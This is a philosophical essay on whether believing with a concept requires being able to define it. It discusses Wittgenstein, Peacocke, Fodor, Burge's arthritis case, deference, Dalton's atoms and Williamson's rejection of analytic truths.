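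In *The Socratic fallacy undone*, Futter (2019) defends Socrates in another way. When Laches fails to define courage, he complains that he has it in mind but cannot put it into words. Futter thinks Socrates takes such a failure to mean only that the speaker has not yet stated what he knows. Socrates does hold that anyone who knows something about virtue can state the whole of it, but a person may need long questioning before doing so. If "can" in premise 3 is understood just as broadly, the child who sorts plates and coins may be able to define a circle even if "round" is all the child has to offer now. The definition argument then no longer implies that believers have an articulated definition.

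Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, accepts that Plato thought knowledge requires definitions but denies that this is a fallacy, because it follows from Plato's demanding notion of knowledge. Plato did not demand as much of belief. In the *Meno*, Socrates observes that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as a guide who knows the road. Wolfsdorf notes that Socrates strongly believes it would be unjust to escape from prison, though he does not claim to know it. So Socrates has a belief about injustice without having a definition of justice. Even if knowledge requires definitions, this would not support premise 3, which concerns the grasp of a concept that any belief requires.

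### Knowing what a game is

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) asks readers to look for something that all games have in common. Chess can be won or lost, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Noughts and crosses takes little skill, and some card games depend mostly on luck. Wittgenstein finds overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family, but no feature common to all games. Most people still know what a game is, and in section 75 he asks, "What does it mean, to know it and not be able to say it?"

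People who grasp a concept but can't define it may have an unformulated definition in mind, which they would recognise if somebody stated it. Wittgenstein suggests instead that the explanations they can give already express their whole concept. For example, to explain what a game is, they can describe various games, show how one might invent similar ones, and mention things they would hardly count as games.

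In section 78 Wittgenstein compares knowing how high Mont Blanc is, knowing how people use the word "game", and knowing how a clarinet sounds. It would be odd to know the mountain's height in feet and be unable to say it, but it isn't odd to be able to pick out a clarinet in an orchestra and have no words for its sound. Premise 3 is plausible only if knowing what a circle or a game is resembles knowing the height of a mountain.

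The philosopher Bernard Suits later defined playing a game, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), as roughly a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. If Suits was right, Wittgenstein gave up on a definition too soon. But that doesn't help premise 3, because people had been talking and thinking about games for thousands of years without being able to give Suits's definition.

### Where definitions run out

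The geometer's definition of a circle mentions points, a plane and distance. By premise 1, whoever believes the definition must grasp these concepts too, and by premise 3 they must then be able to define each of them. Euclid defined a point as that which has no part. This uses the concept PART, which needs a definition in its turn. The demand can continue in only three ways:

1. The definitions go on for ever, each introducing something new.
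2. The definitions come back to a concept that they were supposed to explain.
3. The definitions stop at concepts that people grasp without defining them.

Nobody has infinitely many definitions ready, which rules out the endless series. If the definitions stop at certain concepts, premise 3 is false of those concepts.

A circle of definitions is harder to dismiss, because every concept in it has a definition. Someone might define a point as the place where two lines cross, and a line as the shortest path between two points. But definitions that lead only to one another cannot be what gives people their grasp of the concepts. A person who knew no Hungarian but memorized a Hungarian dictionary could define any word in it with more Hungarian, yet would have no idea which words apply to plates.

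Frisby defends a more attractive kind of circle, described earlier by the philosopher P. F. Strawson. On this view, analysis may end in a web of concepts that people can define in terms of one another, with none more basic than the rest. Perhaps children acquire POINT, LINE and DISTANCE together as they draw, measure and walk about. But then their grasp of these concepts comes from those activities, and they would have it even if they never stated any of the definitions.

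The argument that some concepts are primitive, meaning that they have no analysis, goes back at least to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Some commentators think his argument was only about how concepts are built from other concepts, but Myrdal and Repo (2021), in *Leibniz on Primitive Concepts and Conceiving Reality*, take it to be fundamentally about how thought relates to reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* also concludes that if some concepts have others as logical constituents, some must have none. Locke and Hume thought that people get primitive concepts directly from sensation. According to the encyclopedia, it is mysterious how anyone comes to grasp them, at least if they are not innate. Mathematicians are used to leaving some terms undefined, as David Hilbert did with "point", "line" and "plane" in his 1899 axioms for geometry.

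The regress argument refutes premise 3 as a claim about every concept, but definitions need not stop at CIRCLE. A defender could restrict the premise to concepts that have an analysis, so that the child needs a definition of CIRCLE but not of POINT. The defender would have to justify this restriction, because if people can grasp POINT without a definition, it is unclear why they could not grasp CIRCLE in the same way, even if CIRCLE has an analysis.

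### Application competence

Balaguer and Horgan suggest that someone who cannot define a concept might still grasp it by having *application competence*, the ability to tell correctly what falls under the concept in a suitably wide range of cases, as far as their evidence allows. Psychologists test this ability when they give children shapes to sort. Balaguer and Horgan hold that ordinary understanding requires only application competence, not explicit knowledge of what the concept means. Competent speakers who cannot define a term have only *implicit knowledge* of its meaning.

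The contrast explains why some analyses are obvious and others are not. Most English speakers know explicitly that a bachelor is an unmarried man. Balaguer has proposed that a person has free will if and only if some of the person's decisions are both undetermined and non-random, and the lack of determination produces or increases the non-randomness. Even if this is correct, people could talk sensibly about free will all their lives without suspecting it, because they don't need a theory of free and unfree decisions to recognise them. They could even understand the analysis and doubt it. The analysis is therefore not trivial, and premise 3 is false.

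Balaguer and Horgan add that a correct analysis is in one sense empirical, because people need evidence from experience to establish it. They treat the meanings of words as abstract objects that exist whether or not any word expresses them. Each conception of freedom that philosophers have described corresponds to one such meaning, and asking what free will is means asking which of these meanings the phrase "free will" expresses. The phrase might have meant *yellow flower*, so the answer depends on facts about English. They think the question of which meaning the concept of free will in a person's mind expresses is also empirical, because people answer it by the same method: they consider cases, treat their own verdicts as data, and test proposed analyses against those verdicts.

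Philosophers can do all this in an armchair, because the data are their own verdicts. Balaguer and Horgan think that this is why analysis seems *a priori*, or independent of experience. They distinguish three things one might mean by calling a sentence a priori, depending on what a person has to know already in order to see that it is true without further evidence:

- On the strongest reading, the person need not know what the sentence means. No sentence is a priori in this sense.
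- On the middle reading, implicit knowledge of what the words mean is enough.
- On the weakest reading, the person needs explicit knowledge of what the words mean.

A correct analysis that isn't obvious is a priori only in the weakest sense. Someone who already knew explicitly what "free will" means would need no further evidence to see that the analysis is correct, but that explicit knowledge is hard to acquire.

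The ability to apply a concept correctly may not settle which definition states it best. The child's sorting counts against the pupil's definition, because the Reuleaux triangle is equally wide in every direction and the child, seeing its corners, puts it with the non-circles. But no sorting can favour the equal-distance definition over the most-area definition, since the same plane figures satisfy both. If the child's implicit knowledge consists only in sorting correctly, it cannot single out either definition as what the child means by "circle". Either both definitions state what the child means equally well, or the child's implicit knowledge includes more than the ability to sort correctly.

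### Implicit conceptions

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke also considered how people reach their verdicts. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he proposed that the nature of a concept depends entirely on what it takes to master it, and he tried to state these *possession conditions* for particular concepts. To possess AND, for example, a thinker must find certain inferences compelling without deriving them from anything else. One is the inference from "the plate is round and the cup is blue" to "the plate is round". Another is the inference from the two separate statements to the combined one.

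Verdejo explains that for Peacocke, possessing a concept amounts to knowing the condition something must meet for the concept to apply to it. This account can distinguish concepts that apply to exactly the same things. A person may know the condition for being a square without knowing the condition for being a regular diamond, though every figure meets both or neither. Similarly, the child might know the equal-distance condition but not the most-area condition. The child's knowledge does not have to be explicit.

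In a 1998 paper, Peacocke called such knowledge an *implicit conception*. This is a mental state with a definite content, such as a definition, that influences people's judgments about particular cases. People may be unable to state the content, or may state it wrongly. His historical example is Newton and Leibniz's work on limits.

Suppose that a ball has rolled *t*² metres after *t* seconds. Its average speed between three seconds and *h* seconds later is

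> ((3 + *h*)² − 3²) / *h* = 6 + *h* metres per second.

To find the ball's speed at exactly three seconds, Newton and Leibniz would in effect let *h* vanish and get 6. Such methods gave them many correct results, but they could not explain them properly. If *h* is zero, the division makes no sense, and if it is not zero, the answer is not 6. The philosopher George Berkeley mocked the mathematicians for this in 1734. The American Mathematical Society's *Some thoughts about epsilon and delta* (2019) describes the long struggle that led to the modern definition. Under that definition, 6 + *h* has the limit 6 as *h* approaches zero because, for every positive number ε, there is a positive number δ such that 6 + *h* differs from 6 by less than ε whenever *h* is not zero but differs from zero by less than δ. Here, choosing δ equal to ε is enough.

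Peacocke thinks that Newton and Leibniz had the concept of a limit and an implicit conception of what a limit is. This would explain why their verdicts were right although their explanations were not. The pupil with the constant-width definition is in a similar position, stating a wrong condition but sorting the classroom shapes correctly.

The American philosopher Georges Rey expressed doubts about implicit conceptions in a commentary, *What Implicit Conceptions Are Unlikely To Do* (1998). One reason for doubt is that correct verdicts can have simpler causes. A student who has learned to cancel *h* and then set any remaining *h* to zero will also answer 6, without needing a conception of ε and δ. Telling the difference would require harder cases. For example, *h* × sin(1/*h*) approaches zero as *h* does, but setting *h* to zero means dividing by zero. A person who sees that the limit is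 zero has something better than the student's rule. Historians can look for such cases in Newton's work, but a finite record of right answers will always fit more than one hidden rule.

*Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) also questions whether implicit conceptions are psychologically real, and objects that Peacocke's account makes it hard for different people to share a concept. Two children might sort shapes equally well, one by responding to distances from the middle and the other by responding to how evenly the edge curves. If the implicit conception makes the concept what it is, the children have different concepts, and they do not agree when both say that the plate is a circle. *The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions* (1998) avoids postulating a hidden definition by treating an implicit conception as nothing more than the practical inferences that people are able to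 make.

### Consulting oneself

When philosophers want to know what knowledge is, they ask themselves, which raises a new form of Meno's dilemma. If they do not already know the answer, they seem to be asking the wrong people. Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work* that appealing to implicit knowledge does not fully solve this puzzle.

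Philosophers once widely accepted that knowledge is justified true belief. But someone who looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago may conclude, correctly, that it is three o'clock. This belief is true and justified, yet most people who hear the story agree at once that it is not knowledge. Philosophers took much longer to find cases like this one. Edmund Gettier made such counterexamples famous in 1963, and philosophers have been trying since to find a definition that has none. So people find it very hard to produce a correct analysis, moderately hard to find a counterexample to an incorrect one, and easy to recognise a counterexample.

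The distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge suggests only two levels of difficulty, with cases easy to recognise and the rule hard to state. It doesn't explain how hard it is to find counterexamples. The distinction between fast, careless thinking and slow, careful thinking doesn't explain this either, because the fastest judgements in this field are also the most reliable.

Baumgaertner and Molyneux explain the difficulty by the amount of work involved. They treat a person's concept as a black box that takes a case and returns "yes" or "no" without revealing its criteria. Let *w*(*c*, *t*) be the work of comparing the box's verdict on case *c* with what theory *t* implies about it. If a person has to try *n* cases before finding a counterexample to *t*, the search takes

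> *W*(*t*) = *w*(*c*₁, *t*) + *w*(*c*₂, *t*) + … + *w*(*c*ₙ, *t*).

To find a theory without counterexamples, the person must repeat this search for one theory after another. If that takes *m* theories, the total is

> *W*(*t*₁) + *W*(*t*₂) + … + *W*(*t*ₘ).

If each comparison takes one second, each theory has a hundred cases to check, and there are a thousand theories, then recognising a counterexample takes a second, finding one takes under two minutes, and finding a good theory takes about twenty-eight hours. These figures are invented, but the order of difficulty would be the same with real ones because each harder task involves repeating an easier one many times.

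The tasks also differ in logical form. Recognising a counterexample means checking whether a given case *x* refutes a given theory *y*. Finding one means searching for any *x* that refutes *y*. Finding a correct analysis means finding a *y* that no *x* refutes, and a theory that has passed every test so far may still be refuted by the next case. The same is true of the scientific hypothesis that all ravens are black. Baumgaertner and Molyneux therefore agree with Balaguer and Horgan that analysis resembles empirical research, although its cases are mostly imaginary.

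The pupil's experience with circles fits this account. It is easy to see from its corners that a Reuleaux triangle is not a circle, but harder to think of the shape in the first place. Mathematicians, however, do not have to go through shapes one at a time. They can construct a counterexample by asking which other shapes have constant width, or prove that a definition has no counterexamples, as Steiner's argument does for the most-area definition, given the equal-distance one. Philosophers seldom have such proofs. Huemer (2015) writes in *The Failure of Analysis and the Nature of Concepts* that a century of work has shown many analyses to be incorrect and has produced very few that withstand counterexamples. This may be because the search is long, as Baumgaertner and Molyneux suppose, or because many concepts, like Wittgenstein's GAME, have no definition to find.

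The account leaves open how the box works. It may contain a rule that people cannot consciously access, or a network of connections in which no rule is explicitly stored. In both cases people can use the concept without being able to state its definition, which is enough to reject premise 3.

### Fodor's objection

In *Having Concepts*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that abilities such as sorting and inferring cannot explain what it is to have a concept. He holds that having the concept DOG is simply being able to think about dogs *as such*. The words "as such" matter because you could think about your grandmother's favourite animals, which may be dogs, without having the concept DOG.

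Suppose that all dogs bark and nothing else does. A person who has the concept BARKER but lacks DOG could then sort dogs from other animals perfectly. Asking how this person would sort a dog that did not bark could expose the difference, but hypothetical cases do not help with triangles. Every triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and every such figure is a triangle, so someone who counts angles and someone who counts sides would sort any possible collection of shapes the same way. The sorting shows that a person has the concept TRIANGLE only if the person sorts the shapes *as triangles*, which requires already having the concept. Fodor therefore concludes that explaining what it is to have a concept as an ability to sort is circular.

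Fodor makes the same objection to Peacocke's account of AND. A person might accept the right inferences as a reflex or because of a rare disease. To show a grasp of AND, the person must accept "the plate is round" because they understand that the conjunction they infer it from is true only if both its halves are. But understanding this requires the concept AND.

Erenfryd (2021) argues that those who explain concepts by abilities can avoid the circularity. One way is to separate the concepts a theorist uses from those the thinker must already have. An engineer uses the word "and" to describe a circuit that switches on a lamp only when two buttons are down, but the circuit works without having the concept AND. Similarly, a theorist might describe a whole system of mental states by how they cause one another, and count a state as the thought "P and Q" because of its place in the system. The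 thinker would then have the concept because of this organisation, and would not need it beforehand to become organised this way.

This reply also helps with triangles. People who count angles and people who count sides follow different steps, even if they sort shapes into the same piles. They would make different mistakes if some corners were hidden, and they find different facts obvious. An account of concepts as abilities can include these differences as well as the final sorting.

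Fodor could answer that the steps involve concepts, such as SIDE and ANGLE. The theorist would then have to explain those concepts in the same way, until reaching states that involve no concepts, and nobody has yet worked this out in detail for a human mind. Fodor's proposal is easier to accept but explains less, since it leaves open what makes a thought a thought about triangles as such. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, doubts that having a concept is any kind of ability to think. Someone might have a concept but be unable to use it in thought, just as a paralysed person has legs but cannot walk.

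None of this makes premise 3 defensible. If Fodor is right, a person has the concept CIRCLE by being able to think about circles, and does not have to define them. His argument does limit what the child's sorting shows. The sorting is good evidence that the child thinks of the plate as a circle, but a machine could sort the same way without thinking about circles.

### The child and the coin machine

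Britain's fifty-pence coin has seven corners and seven curved sides, and like the Reuleaux triangle it is equally wide in every direction. A machine that checks only width treats it like a round coin of the same width. The coin is also a circle by the pupil's definition. But when the teacher hands it over, the pupil can notice the corners, deny that the coin is a circle and give up the definition. The machine has only its one test, and nothing that happens to it would count as finding out that the test is wrong. The patient in Burge's example, who has a mistaken idea of what arthritis is, accepts a doctor's correction much as the pupil accepts the teacher's.

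An engineer could add a camera that detects corners, and the machine would then sort coins as well as the child does. The child would still do more with the results. After judging that the plate is a circle, the child expects it to roll on its edge and looks for a round lid to cover it. When the plate looks oval from the side, the child may say that it looks squashed but is really round. The machine only compares measurements with a standard and opens or closes a gate, and nothing in it corresponds to the difference between looking round and being round.

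Fodor stresses that whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because the same concepts occur in both thoughts. Similarly, a child who can think that the plate is a circle and that the table is square can think that the table is a circle, wonder whether the moon is one, or wish that the biscuit were. These abilities come in degrees, and a very young child may have only some of them. But a child can have them all without being able to define a circle, and a coin machine would not gain any of them by displaying the geometer's definition each time it accepted a coin.

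## Believing with a concept one only partly understands

The child who sorts plates and coins cannot define a circle but rarely gets a case wrong. Under premise 1 of the definition argument, believing a proposition requires grasping every concept in it. The child's beliefs about circles are consistent with this premise, because the child grasps CIRCLE well enough to apply it. Some people, however, lack a correct definition of a concept and also make mistakes about which cases it covers. Philosophers use the term *incomplete understanding* for thinking with a concept while being ignorant or mistaken about what it covers. If this is possible, either premise 1 is false or grasping a concept requires very little.

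### The patient with arthritis

The standard example, from Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979), has three steps. In the first, a man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He thinks that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. One day he tells his doctor he is afraid that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a definition the man could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

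The second step changes only the man's community. He has the same body, diseases and pains, and he hears and says the same words at the same times from birth until he reports his fear. But the doctors, dictionary-makers and informed lay people around him also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including some outside the joints. In both situations, he has never heard whether the word can apply to an ailment in the thigh.

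In the third step, Burge concludes that the man in the second community has no beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" means something else there, no other word he knows means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. Let *tharthritis* be the wider class of ailments his word covers. He believes he has tharthritis in his thigh, and he may well be right. Everything inside him is the same in both situations, but his beliefs differ, so what people believe depends partly on how others around them use words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that philosophers commonly rejected such views when Burge first proposed them, but that few do now. It attributes the views' appeal to the fact that nobody is omniscient. People can think about electrons without being infallible about what electrons are.

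The first step already puts pressure on premise 1, because it describes a man who believes something about arthritis while being wrong about what arthritis is. One might reply that he had a private concept all along, THARTHRITIS, in both communities. But then the doctor's remark would not have contradicted anything he believed, and he would have had no reason to change his mind. (Burge also rejects the suggestion that the man was mistaken only about the word.)

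### The pupil abroad

The pupil who defines a circle as a figure equally wide in every direction fits Burge's first step. The pupil has beliefs about circles but a wrong definition of one, which the teacher can correct.

The second step is to imagine a country where mathematicians use "circle" for every figure of constant width, but where schools use the same classroom shapes as ours. A pupil there has had the same lessons as our pupil and says the same things, but there the pupil's definition matches the textbook's. By Burge's reasoning, the two pupils believe different things when they say that the plate is a circle. The difference is easy to miss because both beliefs are true. But if each pupil has read that all the manhole covers in the capital are "circles", and some of the covers are Reuleaux triangles, our pupil has a false belief about the covers and the other pupil has a true one.

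Unlike Burge's patient, the pupils have a definition that fits one concept and a sensitivity to corners that fits another. Nothing in the patient favours the narrow use of "arthritis" over the wide one, so only the community can decide between them. Both pupils would at first deny that a Reuleaux triangle is a circle. The first pupil's teacher would agree and correct the definition, whereas the second pupil's teacher would correct the denial. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, defines individualism as the doctrine that our mental states depend only on what goes on inside our bodies. An individualist could say that both pupils have the concept CIRCLE, because their own judgements determine which concept they have, and that the second has attached it to a word that means something else.

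### An individualist's reply

In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey (1993) defends individualism by imagining Arthur, a specialist who works out the concept of arthritis for himself before his language has a word for it. Arthur's belief that arthritis is painful therefore cannot depend on how others use the word. McKinsey concludes that Burge's case shows at most that a person's beliefs depend on the community when the person's own grasp of the concept is inadequate.

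Burge tried to extend the result to people who understand "arthritis" perfectly but live among people who use it more widely. McKinsey thinks this extension is absurd. If rheumatologists voted one evening to widen the term and everyone but you heard the news, you would still have the concept of arthritis the next morning.

These arguments don't support premise 1, which covers every believer, including those whose grasp of the concept is inadequate. McKinsey's other proposal does support it. McKinsey thinks that when we say the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, we mean that, *as regards arthritis*, he believes he has it in his thigh. This is a *de re* report, which identifies the disease the belief is about but not how the patient thinks of it. He may think of it merely as "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'". In the second community this description refers to tharthritis, so he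 has no belief about arthritis there. On this reading, the patient has a belief about arthritis without using the concept, so he is not a counterexample to premise 1.

In support, McKinsey imagines that Arthur describes the nameless joint condition he is studying to a hypochondriac friend, who bets that he has it in his thigh. It seems right to say that the friend believes he has arthritis in his thigh, although he does not understand the concept or have a word for it. Burge could not explain this belief by appealing to what a word means in the friend's community.

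Burge had considered and rejected the de re reading, partly because the word "arthritis" seems to capture the patient's point of view. The patient thinks, of the condition in his thigh, that it is arthritis. McKinsey answers that this may only mean that the patient thinks, of that condition and of arthritis, that the first is the second.

McKinsey argues that the patient does not use the concept of arthritis, since he obviously does not believe that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh. But this argument replaces a concept with its definition inside a belief report, and Frege, Carnap and Mates all gave reasons to distrust that step. If the child can believe that the plate is a circle without believing that its edge is equally far from a centre, then the patient can believe that he has arthritis in his thigh without believing that he has inflamed joints there.

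The proposal also makes strict belief rare. Few people fully understand what diabetes, a virus or a minor chord is, so most could have only de re beliefs about them. The pupil would also have had only de re beliefs about circles before learning about the Reuleaux triangle. McKinsey is not greatly worried about losing this argument, because an individualist can still distinguish the beliefs that people hold with complete understanding. This distinction may be useful, since the patient and the doctor could both believe that arthritis is painful while being in quite different states of mind.

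Donald Davidson also criticised Burge's view that social usage determines the contents of thoughts. Davidson thought that what speakers mean depends on how one would best interpret their behaviour. Jackman argues in *Individualism and Interpretation* that one can accept Davidson's approach to interpretation and still treat language as social.

### What there is to understand

The American philosopher Kent Bach could see how someone might use a *word* without fully understanding it, but he had no idea what understanding a concept could be "over and above possessing it". If the patient can think that he has arthritis, he has the concept of arthritis, and Bach saw nothing more that understanding it could require.

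In *Intellect and Concept*, Rattan (2010) agrees with Bach that possessing a concept is just being able to have thoughts with it, but holds that *mastering* some concepts takes more. Logic students who can reliably tell valid arguments from invalid ones possess the concept of validity. They understand it better if they can also say that an argument is valid if and only if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, and can use this to justify a verdict on a difficult case.

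Rattan imagines a keen debater, Liam, who tries to work out for himself what validity is. He first supposes that a valid argument is one with a true conclusion. But he sees that this would wrongly make it valid to infer that Saturn has rings from the premise that Mercury is a planet. He then reflects that he often beats opponents by deriving a contradiction from what they say, and decides that valid arguments are those with contradictory conclusions, which is almost exactly wrong. Throughout, Liam has beliefs about validity, some of them justified, and his verdicts about examples eventually lead him to the correct analysis.

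Burge later answered the same worry by separating concepts from conceptions. Abath explains in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is* (2020) that, for Burge, a concept has a correct definition, which its users often do not know. A person's *conception* is whatever the person can spell out about the things that fall under the concept. The patient has the concept of arthritis but a partly wrong conception of it. Abath thinks Burge left it unclear what these unknown definitions are, and proposes dropping the phrase "incomplete understanding". For Abath, having the concept of arthritis is knowing what arthritis is, and knowing *what* something is comes in degrees, unlike knowing *that* something is so. The patient can give several true answers and one false one to the question of what arthritis is, so he knows in part what it is.

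Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, makes a more elaborate distinction. A person possesses a concept at least *nominally* if the person has beliefs, desires or other such attitudes towards propositions that contain it. This is compatible with several kinds of weakness:

- misunderstanding, as when the patient thinks that arthritis can occur in a thigh;
- gaps, as when someone in another of Burge's examples does not know whether a contract has to be in writing;
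- having the attitude only because our ordinary practice of describing others credits the person with it, as may happen with animals and small children.

To possess the concept *determinately* is to possess it without any of these weaknesses. Bealer also defines it positively, by how people would answer questions about the concept if they had all the intelligence, attention and further concepts they needed. Roughly, people who understand a proposition determinately cannot settle on a wrong answer by thought alone, and they could correctly settle what a property is.

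On this account, the pupil may possess CIRCLE determinately and simply have made a mistake about it, whereas the patient possesses ARTHRITIS only nominally. A cleverer version of the pupil could think of the Reuleaux triangle, notice its corners and correct the definition without help, but the patient could not discover by thinking alone that doctors use the word "arthritis" only for joint disease.

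Given these distinctions, it is hard to find one sense of "grasp" that makes both premise 1 and premise 3 of the definition argument true. If grasping a concept is just possessing it, premise 1 is true but amounts to little more than the claim that people can think what they think. Premise 3 is then false, because the patient possesses ARTHRITIS but cannot state what arthritis is. If grasping a concept is mastering it in Rattan's sense, premise 3 is true, because such mastery includes explicit knowledge of the analysis. But premise 1 is then false, because Liam has beliefs about validity long before he masters the concept.

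### Believing and doubting one thought

At one point Liam believes that an argument is valid if and only if it is valid, but doubts that it is valid if and only if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. If the analysis states the same concept as "valid", then Liam both believes and doubts a single thought. This breaks the norm that nobody should take conflicting attitudes to a single thought, which Rattan calls *transparency*. The Fregean test for sameness of thoughts rests on this norm.

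Followers of Frege cannot easily give up transparency, because it is their reason for distinguishing sense from reference. If Liam can rationally take conflicting attitudes to one thought, so can an astronomer who doubts that the morning star is the evening star, and senses no longer seem necessary.

Rattan replies that Liam does violate the norm but has an excuse. When Liam reflects on validity, he is thinking about the concept as well as with it. A person can encounter a concept in two ways without realising it is the same one, just as an astronomer can see a planet in the morning and again in the evening without realising it is the same planet. Recognising that the concept is the same can be an intellectual achievement. Rattan thinks we should count two thoughts in the astronomer's case but only one in Liam's, because only Liam has made a conceptual mistake.

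This excuse is available to people who are reflecting on their concepts. It is less clear that it helps a pupil who accepts that a plate is a circle but doubts that all points on its edge are equally far from the middle, because the pupil is thinking about the plate rather than about a concept. If the two propositions are the same, the pupil needs a different excuse, such as Salmon's idea that people can grasp one proposition under two guises. If they are different, the pupil has done nothing irrational.

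### What deference contributes

Many philosophers explain incomplete understanding by *deference*, a readiness to let others correct one about what one's word or concept applies to. Peacocke, whose possession conditions require mastery, sets a lower standard for attributing beliefs to people who lack it. In a passage that Abath quotes, he gives three conditions that are together enough for us to say that someone believes something to be red:

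- the person is willing to assert sincerely a sentence that contains "red" or a translation of it;
- the person has some minimal knowledge of what kind of thing the word stands for, for example that it is a colour word;
- the person defers to other members of the community in using the word.

With "arthritis" in place of "red" and "disease" in place of "colour", the patient satisfies all three.

Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, argues that deference explains much less than philosophers suppose. According to most theories, a thought contains a concept because the thinker has certain dispositions, such as a tendency to apply the concept to the right things or to draw the right inferences with it. The patient lacks some of these dispositions, and deferring does not give them to him. Greenberg considers two forms of deference: an intention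 to mean whatever the experts mean, and a tendency to change one's usage on noticing that it differs from theirs. The patient could have had both for years and still been ready to apply "arthritis" to a thigh. Deference strong enough to give people the experts' dispositions would not help either, because most people who think about modems or viruses do not defer in that way.

This causes a problem even for Fodor, who does not think having a concept depends on what people know. On his theory of content, roughly, a mental symbol stands for the property that most fundamentally governs its use. If rheumatoid ailments in general govern the patient's use of his symbol, it stands for them. Greenberg points out that the patient then has a full grasp of a different concept, not an incomplete grasp of ARTHRITIS.

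Even if deference is simply a second way of having a concept, we still need to explain what makes the doctor's and the patient's thoughts contain the same one. Greenberg tentatively suggests that the doctor and the patient are both *responsible* to the same standard. The doctor meets it and the patient does not, which is why the patient's belief about his thigh is a mistake. Deferring to others is one way of becoming responsible to a standard, but Greenberg thinks there are other ways.

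Some people with incomplete understanding do not defer to anybody. A philosophy student may work out that a promise creates only an obligation that other duties can override, without knowing that philosophers have a term for this. Someone else may have mastered a concept at school and forgotten part of it without realising. In another of Burge's examples, a fluent speaker comes to believe that sofas are religious artefacts or works of art, not furniture for sitting on. This person knows what everybody else thinks about sofas and believes they are wrong. We would still say that the person has beliefs about sofas.

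### Dalton's atoms

If a believer need not have mastered a concept, perhaps somebody else must have. Greenberg distinguishes four positions on who has to master it:

1. the thinker;
2. either the thinker or some other person to whom the thinker defers;
3. either the thinker or the people to whom the thinker defers, taken together;
4. nobody.

Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, defends the view that a person can think with a concept that no one has fully mastered. One of the examples is Newton's work on limits, since neither he nor any of his contemporaries had mastered the concept.

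The English chemist John Dalton, whom Burge has also discussed in this connection, is another test case. In 1808 Dalton began to publish a theory that each chemical element consists of atoms of a characteristic weight, and he took atoms to be indivisible. No chemist of the time could have told him that atoms have parts. Physicists began to discover this only in 1897, when J. J. Thomson showed that some particles are much lighter than any atom. Dalton also spoke of "compound atoms" of water, so he did not distinguish atoms from molecules as chemists now do.

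It is natural to say that Dalton wrongly believed that atoms were indivisible. If so, the first three positions face a difficulty, because there was no expert or group of experts with the mastery he lacked. A defender of those positions could say that Dalton had a different concept, INDIVISIBLE PARTICLE OF AN ELEMENT. But nothing falls under that concept, so his claim that the atoms of different elements differ in weight would not have been about the atoms that chemists weigh today. Nor would Thomson's successors have corrected Dalton, since they would have been talking about something else.

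A better defence is that being indivisible was never part of the concept ATOM. Perhaps Dalton just had a theory that atoms were indivisible, and had mastered the concept in spite of it. Greenberg's general answer to such defences is that mastery of a concept has to involve enough to distinguish it from every other concept. If we lower the requirements until Dalton meets them, they may no longer distinguish ATOM from a concept that also covers molecules. This is a reasonable worry, though it depends on how much of modern chemistry belongs to the concept ATOM, which is disputed.

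If Dalton did have the concept, deference to others cannot explain why he was answerable to a standard that nobody knew. The standard more likely came from the particles themselves. Dalton wanted to describe whatever combines in fixed proportions when hydrogen burns to form water, and his theory was right or wrong depending on what those particles are like.

### Every vixen is a vixen

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that having a concept doesn't require accepting any particular belief. On this view, a person could have the concept of an atom without accepting even that every atom is an atom, though Dalton presumably did accept it. As Rattan explains, Williamson is arguing against the idea of analytic thoughts, which are thoughts that anyone who grasps them must accept. A typical candidate is the thought that every vixen is a female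 fox.

Williamson picks an even safer candidate, "Every vixen is a vixen", and describes two people who reject it. Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" is true only if there are some Fs, as logicians once commonly held. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. Stephen thinks that a sentence about a borderline case is neither true nor false, and that some ancestors of modern foxes are borderline cases of vixens. He thinks it is neither true nor false that if such an animal is a vixen then it is a vixen, so the general claim is not true either. Both speak fluent English. One would have to argue with them about logic to change their minds, because explaining what "every" or "vixen" means would not help.

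Someone who notices that the rim of every plate and coin has small bumps may conclude that nothing is really a circle. If they also share Peter's view of "every", they will likewise reject "Every circle is a circle". Yet they still seem to understand what a circle is, and even to be unusually strict about what counts as one.

Williamson treats inferences similarly. The logician Vann McGee doubts *modus ponens*, which infers "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Before the 1980 American presidential election, the Republican Ronald Reagan led the Democrat Jimmy Carter in the polls, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But it was not reasonable to conclude that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to. Whether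 or not this is a real counterexample, McGee evidently understands the word "if". That makes it harder to accept Peacocke's claim that nobody can possess the concept AND without finding certain inferences compelling.

Peacocke could answer that Peter and McGee are still inclined to accept what they reject. They may be, but years of holding a theory can weaken such an inclination, and it would be strange if Peter could no longer think about vixens once the inclination was gone. One could also say that he has lost full mastery of the concept, as Greenberg suggests about the person with the theory of sofas. Even so, Peter still has beliefs about vixens, including the belief that there are none.

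If Williamson is right, a person can understand even "A is A" without believing it. In that case "A is A" is not trivial in Ackerman's sense, and the third step of the paradox of analysis is false. A weaker form of the paradox survives, because it is still puzzling how a correct analysis could teach anything to the many people who do accept that a circle is a circle.

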